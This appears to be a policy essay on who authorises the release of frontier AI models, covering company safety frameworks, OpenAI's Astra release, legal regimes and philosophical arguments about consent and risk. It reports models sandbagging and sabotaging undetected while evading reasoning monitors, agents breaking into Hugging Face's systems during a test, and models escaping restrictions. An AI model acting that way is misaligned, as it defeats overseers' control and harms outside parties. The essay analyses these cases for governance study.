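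| Who signs | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An unnamed governance function |
| Who oversees the decision | A board committee; the board can reverse it | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which see the reports | Not stated |
| Who outside the company has a veto | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

Outsiders test models only when the company wants them to. OpenAI will bring in independent testers if it thinks a release warrants it and good ones are available. None of the twelve companies has promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference. Anthropic promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the company's ordinary standard, but not to ask the government's permission.

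Most products need only their maker's approval, and courts deal with the harm afterwards. But governments usually require more when a product, such as a nuclear reactor, could kill thousands of people at once. Even the US military, which also accepts its own risks, needs a users' representative to agree before it accepts a serious one. No such representative, for users or for anyone else, takes part in the decision to release an AI model.

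### Anthropic's promise to pause

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place, whether or not other companies did the same. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

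The old promise already had an exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent ones, on the grounds that this would add little to the danger. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Stelling and colleagues also credit Anthropic with explaining the change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened parts of their frameworks.

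Still, an unconditional promise to pause would have protected third parties in a way that a conditional one does not. Under the old rule, whether Anthropic would stop depended mainly on whether its safeguards were adequate. Now it also depends on how far ahead of its competitors the company is, and the company is the judge of that. Third parties had no say in the change. Councillors in Cumbria declined to rely on a right of withdrawal that a later minister could abolish, and a company can abandon a promise about its own conduct more easily than a minister can.

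### The release of Astra

OpenAI tracks danger in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

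When OpenAI wrote these definitions in April 2025, it had no model at the Critical level and expected to revise the framework before it had one. It promised that if a model reached that level, it would halt further development until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls.

The public first learned from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety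 rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Astra was the first model to receive this rating, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

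Some evidence supported the decision. OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Further safeguards are meant to catch much of what the model does not refuse. OpenAI also gave the models tasks designed to draw them into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their work. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of these tests and Astra in none.

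The company also disclosed evidence against it. OpenAI monitors the model partly by reading its written reasoning, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI replies that testers had told the model to do this, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. But six days after the release, OpenAI amended its detailed account of the model's safety, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to add that an absence of failures in such tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

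Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview names the people who approved the release, though under the framework it would have been OpenAI's leadership. Neither gives a probability that Astra will contribute to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. "Sufficiently" therefore means whatever OpenAI's leaders thought sufficient. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that it was not much of a commitment because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

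It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It stopped a good deal of work, at what it called great cost, and a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold on 18 August. But it continued training on a smaller scale under stricter controls. The promise also required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, so the company could end the halt by writing them down. It was working out its new security requirements during the same weeks it had to decide how much work could resume.

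That reverses the usual order. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that in established practice an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then measures the risk and compares the two. An organisation that sets the criteria when it already has a finished product and a launch to plan will find it hard not to choose criteria that the product meets. OpenAI may have avoided doing so, and its decision may well have been a good one, but outsiders could have judged this more easily if the company had written the Critical standard in 2025.

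### Harm before release

Approval at the time of release came too late to protect Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved. Axios reports that other leading companies' models have also escaped their restrictions during tests.

Hugging Face was clearly a third party, since it had agreed to nothing and its systems were not part of the test. It was in a similar position to a volunteer's partner in the proposed Zika trial. In that case, however, the researchers asked beforehand what they owed to bystanders and concluded that they should not yet run the trial.

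OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the model was more dangerous to outsiders in the laboratory than it would have been on sale. This is partly a consequence of testing properly, because OpenAI tests versions that hardly ever refuse requests so that it can find out what a determined attacker could get from a model. As a result, a model can harm people outside the company before anyone has decided to release it, and perhaps even if the company would never have released it.

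OpenAI has since tightened its rules for tests and training. It now automatically monitors its most capable models whenever they use tools in either setting. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is some evidence that the company takes the problem seriously. But these are still internal rules, and in July the danger they address fell on someone outside the company.

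### Ability and risk

High and Critical are capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that trigger safeguards. A risk threshold would instead combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A model can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other, because risk also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face.

Suppose a model could help someone black out a country. A thousand people a year try to use it for this, the safeguards stop 99.9 per cent of them, and each person who gets through has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly chance of a blackout is then about 1 in 1,000. If the safeguards stop only 99 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 100. The model has the same ability in both cases, so it would be on the same side of any capability threshold.

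OpenAI had a written definition for deciding whether Astra was capable enough to need stronger safeguards, but no figure for deciding when those safeguards had made the remaining risk small enough. None of the other companies has such a figure either. Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks describe how bad a harm would have to be. xAI, for example, mentions more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But no company says how likely such a harm may be before it will stop. HSE's criterion for large industrial accidents in Britain includes both a severity and a probability, 50 deaths and 1 in 5,000 a year, and would not limit anything without the probability.

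Leonie Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI companies should define their thresholds primarily in terms of risk. Raman and colleagues see a difficulty with this, because estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very broad range instead of a clear cutoff. A company can at least test what a model is able to do, which is a good reason to use capability thresholds as alarms, like a factory siren that sounds when the pressure in a tank reaches a certain point. But an engineer can explain the highest chance of an explosion that the siren's setting is meant to allow. Choosing a capability threshold also involves a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, and Raman and colleagues point out that this judgement stays implicit.

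### A baseline that moves

Several companies also reserve the right to judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what would exist without it. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. Google DeepMind added a provision to version 3.0 that lets it consider how much riskier its model is than its competitors' models.

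Judging a model only by how much it adds to the existing risk can seem reasonable in a single case, but the total risk can grow large if every company does it. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one company's model, another company protects hardly anybody by refusing to give the same help. Now suppose that the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and that each new model raises the existing chance by a tenth, the most its company allows. After the first release the chance is 1.1 in 1,000, and the next company measures from there. After 25 releases it is nearly 11 in 1,000, although no company has broken its rule. If the companies had measured from the original chance and counted one another's releases, the first release would have used up the whole allowance.

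OpenAI's version has more protection against this. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, but only if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. So if a rival's safeguards stopped 90 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99 per cent, OpenAI could in principle let its own fall to 91 per cent.

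At that moment the effect might be small, because people with bad intentions could already use the rival's model. But if the rival later improved its safeguards to 99 per cent, those people would switch to OpenAI's model. Each company's laxity would have been harmless only while the other was also lax. The requirement to stay ahead of the worst competitor prevents a race to the bottom, but it does not limit total risk. The word "meaningfully" does not limit it either if several companies apply that test one after another.

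A baseline need not move, and OpenAI uses a fixed one elsewhere in the framework. To decide whether a model is High in biology, it asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later releases don't affect the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has objected that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. That may be true, but sparing the company that disadvantage would impose additional risk on everyone.

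### Marks out of a hundred

Stelling and colleagues, who mostly work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, compared all twelve frameworks with practice in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They marked each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted parts: finding risks, comparing them with a stated tolerance, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A firm promise earned a higher mark than a statement that the company "may" do something. One or two researchers marked the frameworks first, and two others checked the marks for consistency.

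| Company | Overall | Comparing risks with a tolerance | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
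| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

Anthropic's score is for version 2.2, so it still includes credit for the promise to pause. The median score was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which suggests that many of the gaps come from choice rather than the difficulty of the subject. It would have scored 75 per cent in governance, where other industries have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades.

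The marks measure what companies put in writing, so a careful company that publishes little scores badly, and one that makes promises it does not keep scores well. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised to share its test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the cybersecurity thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

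There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Its criteria come from an earlier paper that several of the same researchers worked on, and they describe an ideal that no AI company has achieved. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi company, write its framework, which came third. Rankings also vary with the method. AI Lab Watch, which looked at companies' safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent but Meta only 5.

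Stelling and colleagues checked whether companies sought outside guidance or public input when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Almost every company scored zero. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent for drawing on published research and information from industry forums, but neither involves asking the public. Earlier the same year, Raman and colleagues had recommended that companies and governments set thresholds by deliberating with a wide range of people. The companies had also promised in Seoul to take outside advice.

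A consultation could help, although most people know little about AI safety tests and a company could hold a few meetings and then do what it had planned. Britain's regulators faced the same difficulty with nuclear power, but they gave Barnes something definite to challenge by publishing their limits for comment. OpenAI has not named a figure for the risk it tolerates, so a member of the public who thinks it is too high cannot say by how much.

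### What the law adds

Governments have begun to turn the frameworks into legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it complies with the laws of California and the European Union, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the basis for its decisions.

| | Is it binding? | What a company must do | Who decides how much risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
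| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | The company |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 1 January 2027 | Publish its safety rules and report serious incidents | The company |
| White House accord | No | Have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | The company |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The Act is; signing the Code is optional | State criteria for accepting risk and proceed only if they are met | The company, under the European Commission's supervision |

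California's law mainly requires disclosure, and a company needs no permit to release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The legislature attached no probability to those figures. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters after what happened to Hugging Face.

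A company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make vague ones. For example, a company that has written that it "may" pause can hardly violate its framework by continuing.

New York nearly set a legal limit on risk itself. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, which contains no such ban. Judges have long experience of deciding what "unreasonable" means, even though it is not a numerical limit. British courts have defined "reasonably practicable" in much the same way.

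President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord in September 2026. An outside auditor could tell the public whether a company follows its own procedures. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored its auditor would break no law. The President also did not accept any particular level of risk on the public's behalf, though he must do so when he approves the most dangerous nuclear launches into space.

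The European Union comes closest to regulating the acceptance of risk itself. A company that signs the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, must carry out a "systemic risk acceptance determination". It must explain how it will decide whether each large-scale risk is acceptable, allow a margin for error, and proceed only if the risk meets its criteria. The company chooses the criteria but must justify them in a document that it sends to the EU's AI Office. Officials can therefore question a judgement that would otherwise stay inside the company.

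Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act against makers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The European Commission can order a model off the market, which is closer to a veto than any power held by another body outside the companies. But it does not license models before release, as Britain's nuclear regulator licenses reactor sites, and OpenAI needed no European permit when it released Astra a month after the Commission's powers took effect. An order to withdraw a model would protect Europeans from some kinds of misuse at home, but they would still be exposed to a catastrophe that began with the same model in a country where it remained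 on sale, or in the laboratory that made it.

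## Can AI developers justify going ahead without public authorisation?

OpenAI did not need a permit to release Astra, but a lawful act can still wrong the people it endangers. Häggström argues that the leading AI companies wrong everyone because they are building ever more powerful systems, cannot offer any meaningful guarantee that one of these will not kill us all, and have not asked for our consent. He concludes that this is morally impermissible.

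Häggström finds three differences between the taxi driver in his example and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who in August 2025 was about to release GPT-5. The driver asked the passengers before trying to jump the bridge, but Altman had not asked the public. The jump would endanger four people, while an AI that escaped human control could kill eight billion. The passengers also know that the chance of a crash is 1 per cent, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new model. Häggström thinks that all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. The third is the weakest reason, because a risk that nobody can estimate may be far smaller than people fear as well as far larger.

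The charge also rests on statements by the developers' own leaders, which show that they know about the danger. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May 2023 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed an open letter on the risk of extinction from AI.

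The philosopher Émile Torres calls the companies' conduct tyranny in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Torres imagines a fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might detonate and kill everyone in North America, and a burger chain predicting a 25 per cent chance that all its customers will die. The authorities would rush to stop both. The fertiliser is the closer comparison because the executives' estimates mostly concern systems that nobody has finished building, not the chatbots on sale today.

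The executives also admit that they have no mandate. When Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). In the same interview, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making these decisions (CBS News). Altman told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Ten years earlier, he had told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let people across much of the world elect representatives to a new governing board, but, as Torres points out, OpenAI never did so.

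These admissions do not prove that anyone has acted wrongly. The head of a drug company is also unelected, but she needs a regulator's approval before selling a new drug. Amodei and Altman have both asked governments for rules, and a company cannot create a public authority by itself. But they are going ahead without waiting for governments to respond, so they need some other justification. They might argue that the people at risk stand to gain, that somebody else would build the technology anyway, or that the danger is too speculative to need special permission.

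### Surgery or Russian roulette

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes the most detailed case that people stand to gain from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to heart surgery, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation he can expect to live only a few months. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless somebody learns how to stop ageing, which superintelligence might do.

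Bostrom's simplest test compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. If it goes well, people can expect to live another L₁ years, and without superintelligence they can expect another L₀. Since the dead get no more years, the launch gives people (1 − x) × L₁ years on average. This is more than L₀ if

x < 1 − L₀ / L₁.

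For L₀, Bostrom takes the world's life expectancy at birth, about 73 years, subtracts the median age, a little over 30, and rounds to 40. For L₁, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07 per cent. Someone who always faced that chance could expect to live about 1,400 years. A launch would therefore increase life expectancy if the chance of surviving it were higher than 40 divided by 1,400, or just under 3 per cent, which means that the risk of killing everybody could be as high as about 97 per cent.

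That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a remaining life expectancy of 60 years. The test then allows a risk of 33 per cent.

The limit also depends on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom's middle assumption is that a year of life counts for 3 per cent less for each year a person has to wait for it. If someone's yearly chance of death is m and the discount rate is d, the life ahead of them is worth 1/(m + d) years. The 40 years then count as about 18 and the 1,400 years as about 33, which lowers the limit from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises again.

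| Life expectancy after success | Highest risk allowed, no discounting | With 3 per cent discounting | With discounting, and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% | 72% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% | 58% |

The lowest figure here, 15 per cent, falls within Amodei's range, so whether his estimate passes the test can depend on assumptions about medicine and patience that nobody can check.

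The simple test also leaves out the option of waiting, which a heart patient would consider if a better surgeon were on the way. In Bostrom's next model, safety research gradually reduces the risk, but about 2.5 per cent of people die each year in the meantime. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of what is left every year. Without discounting, the best wait under his formula is about nine years, which brings the risk down to 19 per cent. Another year of research would then reduce the risk by just under 2 percentage points. But 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and each of them would have had an 81 per cent chance of a very long life, so the loss would be about as large as the gain.

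If research removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, then under the same formula it would be best to launch immediately, even at a 50 per cent risk, because waiting would achieve so little. This is an odd result for a developer to rely on, since it gives a company less reason to wait when its safety team is learning less.

Bostrom also adjusts the model for most people's dislike of gambling with their lives. He observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. This adjustment favours a later launch. He also expects safety researchers to learn fastest once they have a finished system to study. In many versions of the model, the best course is therefore what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it fully.

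He says that his models count only people who are alive today, so they give no weight to the loss of every later generation. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and lists many ways in which an attempted pause could backfire, such as shifting the work to less scrupulous developers or becoming a permanent ban. A company that cited his 97 per cent figure as permission to go ahead would be claiming more than he does.

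### The patient decides

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent". Bostrom's calculations assume that people mainly want long and pleasant lives for themselves and those they know, but Häggström also cares about future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks she would probably find the question mad. Going ahead on the grounds that she misunderstands her own interests would be paternalism, and he does not favour taking paternalism as far as killing her. He asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, not of everyone.

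The comparison with surgery supports Häggström's case more than the developers'. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would multiply her life expectancy by 35. Bostrom's figures could at most support a claim of hypothetical consent, which cannot replace asking people.

A single launch decision would also apply to everybody, even though people's interests differ. Suppose a successful launch would give each person 20 extra years. A man with five years left would then have 25, so under the simple test he should accept any risk below 80 per cent. A child with 70 years left would have 90, which lowers the limit to 22 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, the man should want the launch and the child's parents should oppose it. Bostrom recognises this conflict and concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than people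 who are comfortable, and that giving priority to the worst off would bring the best date forward.

This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks delay is harmless. A poor country with few doctors might lose a great deal if rich countries, whose citizens can more easily wait, held the technology back. But nobody has asked people in poor countries whether they want to take the gamble either. What they stand to lose gives them a strong claim to take part in the decision, but it doesn't entitle an American company to make it for them.

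An average can also hide who bears the losses. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models could represent either the chance that everyone dies or the share of humanity expected to die. If it represents the share, a launch certain to kill 96 per cent of people would pass the simple test provided the other 4 per cent went on to live 1,400 years, because the average would be 56 years instead of 40. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender can answer that the test measures only life expectancy, and that a gamble in which everyone has the same chance is fairer than a massacre of the majority. But the massacre would leave survivors who could rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody.

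A patient can also get a second opinion from a surgeon who will not be paid for the operation, but the companies that assess the benefits of superintelligence hope to sell it. According to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*, Altman himself told the Security Council that the industry must not accept too much risk just because the benefits seem too great to delay.

### A limit of 2 per cent

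The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept much less risk than Bostrom's simple test allows. According to Häggström, Aaronson proposed in 2023 that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development, and gave his own as 2 per cent. He reasoned that many other things could wipe us out, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a risk of that size.

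With eight billion people alive, a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths. Häggström hesitates to treat expected deaths as decisive when the probability is tiny, because multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss leads to well-known paradoxes, but 2 per cent is not tiny. He doesn't give his own limit, saying only that it would be far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. Amodei's estimate is between five and twelve times Aaronson's limit, so under Aaronson's rule it would be a good enough reason to halt.

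Aaronson meant the 2 per cent to cover AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release, because the risks accumulate. If 35 models each have an independent 2 per cent chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving them all is 0.98 to the power of 35, or about 49 per cent. To keep the total risk below 2 per cent, each release would have to carry a risk below about 1 in 1,700.

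Real releases are not independent. If companies use similar safety methods, the methods may work for all the models or fail for all of them, which would make the total risk lower than this calculation suggests. Even then, a company that approved one release at 2 per cent would use up all the risk Aaronson was willing to allow for all companies together, for all time.

Even as a limit on the whole enterprise, the figure is the risk one man is willing to accept. Häggström describes it as a matter of individual judgement, and his own limit may well differ. Someone would have to settle whose limit to use before anyone could use it to decide for eight billion people.

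### If somebody else would build it anyway

Many people inside the industry accept that the risk is too high but still think their own company should continue, because its rivals would continue anyway. Häggström lists this belief among four likely explanations of the companies' behaviour. The others are the belief that one's own company must get there first, confidence in one's ability to handle the danger, and ordinary commercial pressure. He stresses that explaining the companies' conduct does not excuse it. Such reasoning has also led people to start new companies. By his account, distrust of DeepMind helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI inspired Anthropic and then xAI. Several developers are now racing each other, although each founder could say that the world needed a more trustworthy one.

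The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is very worried about the race, gives a careful statement of the defence. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* explains why he was leaving a charitable funder to help Anthropic design the character of its AI model, Claude. He believes there is a double-digit probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future, and a serious chance that Anthropic will play an important part in this. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He also denies that medical and economic benefits currently justify it, so he disagrees with anyone who relies on Bostrom's calculations to justify it. He suspects that even a purely selfish person would do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods.

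Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else may build it anyway. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he writes, no company would be allowed to proceed given what is now known. He supports efforts to restrain everyone together, but he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own. He thinks the company probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. There may come a time when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

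Carlsmith's position need not be inconsistent, because a rule for everyone can differ from advice to one company. Suppose that the first superintelligence will decide everybody's fate, and that one built by the companies now in the race would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. A more careful company is considering joining them. It would have an even chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 10 per cent risk if nobody changed pace.

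| What the careful company does | Risk if it finishes first | Risk if another company does | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Joins, and nobody speeds up | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Joins, and everybody hurries | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Joins, then leaves, and the others keep hurrying | – | 30% | 30% |

If the company's entry leaves the pace unchanged, it makes everyone safer. If the extra competition makes every company cut its testing, the world becomes more dangerous, even though the newcomer is still twice as careful as its rivals. With these numbers, joining does harm if haste increases everybody's risk by more than a third. The last row supports Carlsmith's caution about leaving. A company that should never have joined may make things worse by leaving, unless its departure slows the others down.

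A company can examine its own safety methods, but it can only guess how much its presence speeds up its competitors, and it has a strong incentive to guess low. Carlsmith prefers the present situation to one without Anthropic. He adds that anyone making this comparison should also consider what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. He was about to take a salary from the company, and he acknowledges that money and the opinions of colleagues could distort his judgement.

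Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chairs a UN panel on AI, addressed the same Security Council meeting as Altman. He said that "the race is not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. This is true of the companies as a group, but any one of them can reply that its own choice would not stop the rest. Häggström compares those who act on that reply for profit to players who always betray their partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Carlsmith answers that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever others do, so restraint by one company would not lead all of them to hold back.

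Governments could change this by binding every company at once. But Hürriyet Daily News reported that the United States, where the leading companies are based, opposed a global regulator at the same meeting. This supports the companies' claim that they cannot wait for common rules, but it does not entitle them to act in place of the authority they say is missing. If the careful company in the example lowers the overall risk from 20 to 15 per cent, it has a good answer to the complaint that it has made people less safe, but it has still decided for everyone that a 15 per cent risk is worth running.

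### Rules for people in a race

Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's safety teams before resigning, distrusts people's estimates of whether their own participation helps. He notes that plausible arguments of this kind supported both joining the Manhattan Project and using the bomb on Japan. He looks for principles that would limit the damage if the person following them were mistaken, biased or deceived, instead of asking which act seems best.

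He defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad, on the grounds that it is better for the world if you win than if somebody else does. Anyone who races should write down in advance what would make them stop, and have a realistic plan for stopping. An AI company could stop trying to make its models more intelligent while still selling its existing ones and working to make them more reliable.

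Developers who justify going ahead by citing a race should also find out how close their rivals are. Fear of a German bomb launched the Manhattan Project, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left once it was clear that Germany would not build one. Saunders says that anyone who invokes a race with China should use evidence about Chinese data centres rather than a vague fear. Developers should also weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the danger of both sides cutting corners, and seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation even when it seems unlikely to work.

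Other principles apply whether or not there is a race. Decision-makers should seek the broadest legitimate authority possible in the circumstances, ideally including people abroad, and should at least involve people who have no money or power at stake. They should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders would not accept benefits only 1.1 times the harms, because the estimates could easily be wrong by more than that, but he thinks ten times might be enough if independent reviewers checked the case. He suggests even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the Trinity test. Aaronson would accept a risk twenty times as high for AI.

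The companies meet some of these conditions. Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international safety standards, which counts as trying an alternative. Altman also rejected one version of the race defence there. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* reports his warning that a company or country which believes only it can be trusted with the technology can use that belief to justify almost anything.

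Their exit plans are less convincing. Amodei told the council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary", but earlier in the year the company had given up its unconditional promise to pause. Saunders recalls that an early draft of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not say whether the company would release a model it knew posed a Critical risk. A senior executive asked whether people could not imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release such a model unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one. He was still uneasy that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether the company had reduced the risk.

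Carlsmith and Saunders made opposite career choices, but both accept that a race could in principle justify taking part and expect a participant to be ready to stop. They disagree mainly about how far to trust a participant's judgement of its own effects. Saunders's rules are safer for the public on this point, because the people who bear the risk cannot inspect a company's motives but can check whether it has published its conditions for stopping and kept to them. A passenger may take the wheel from an unconscious bus driver without a vote, but the emergency no longer excuses him if he keeps driving after someone qualified has offered to take over.

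### Is the danger too speculative?

Some people dispute that AI developers are running a catastrophic risk. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is more like electricity or the internet than like a new species. They expect it to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They call an AI takeover speculative because we do not know whether the true risk is above zero, whereas we know that nuclear war could happen.

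Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should build resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to those developers' failures. This is a serious objection to requiring public authorisation, because a strict licence might shut out universities and small firms while leaving the technology with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which can afford the legal costs.

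Advocates of permissionless innovation defend a more general rule. Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst whose 2014 book has that title, holds that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. Nobody voted on whether to allow electricity or the internet, and requiring permission whenever somebody could imagine a disaster would have prevented much useful work.

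Häggström thinks developers bear the burden of showing convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He does not require zero risk, and would not worry about a model with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, since crossing the street probably has a greater chance of starting a chain of events that ends it. But he thinks present tests cannot show that the risk is small, because no finite number of tests can cover every situation that will arise in use, and a sufficiently capable model might hide its abilities from testers.

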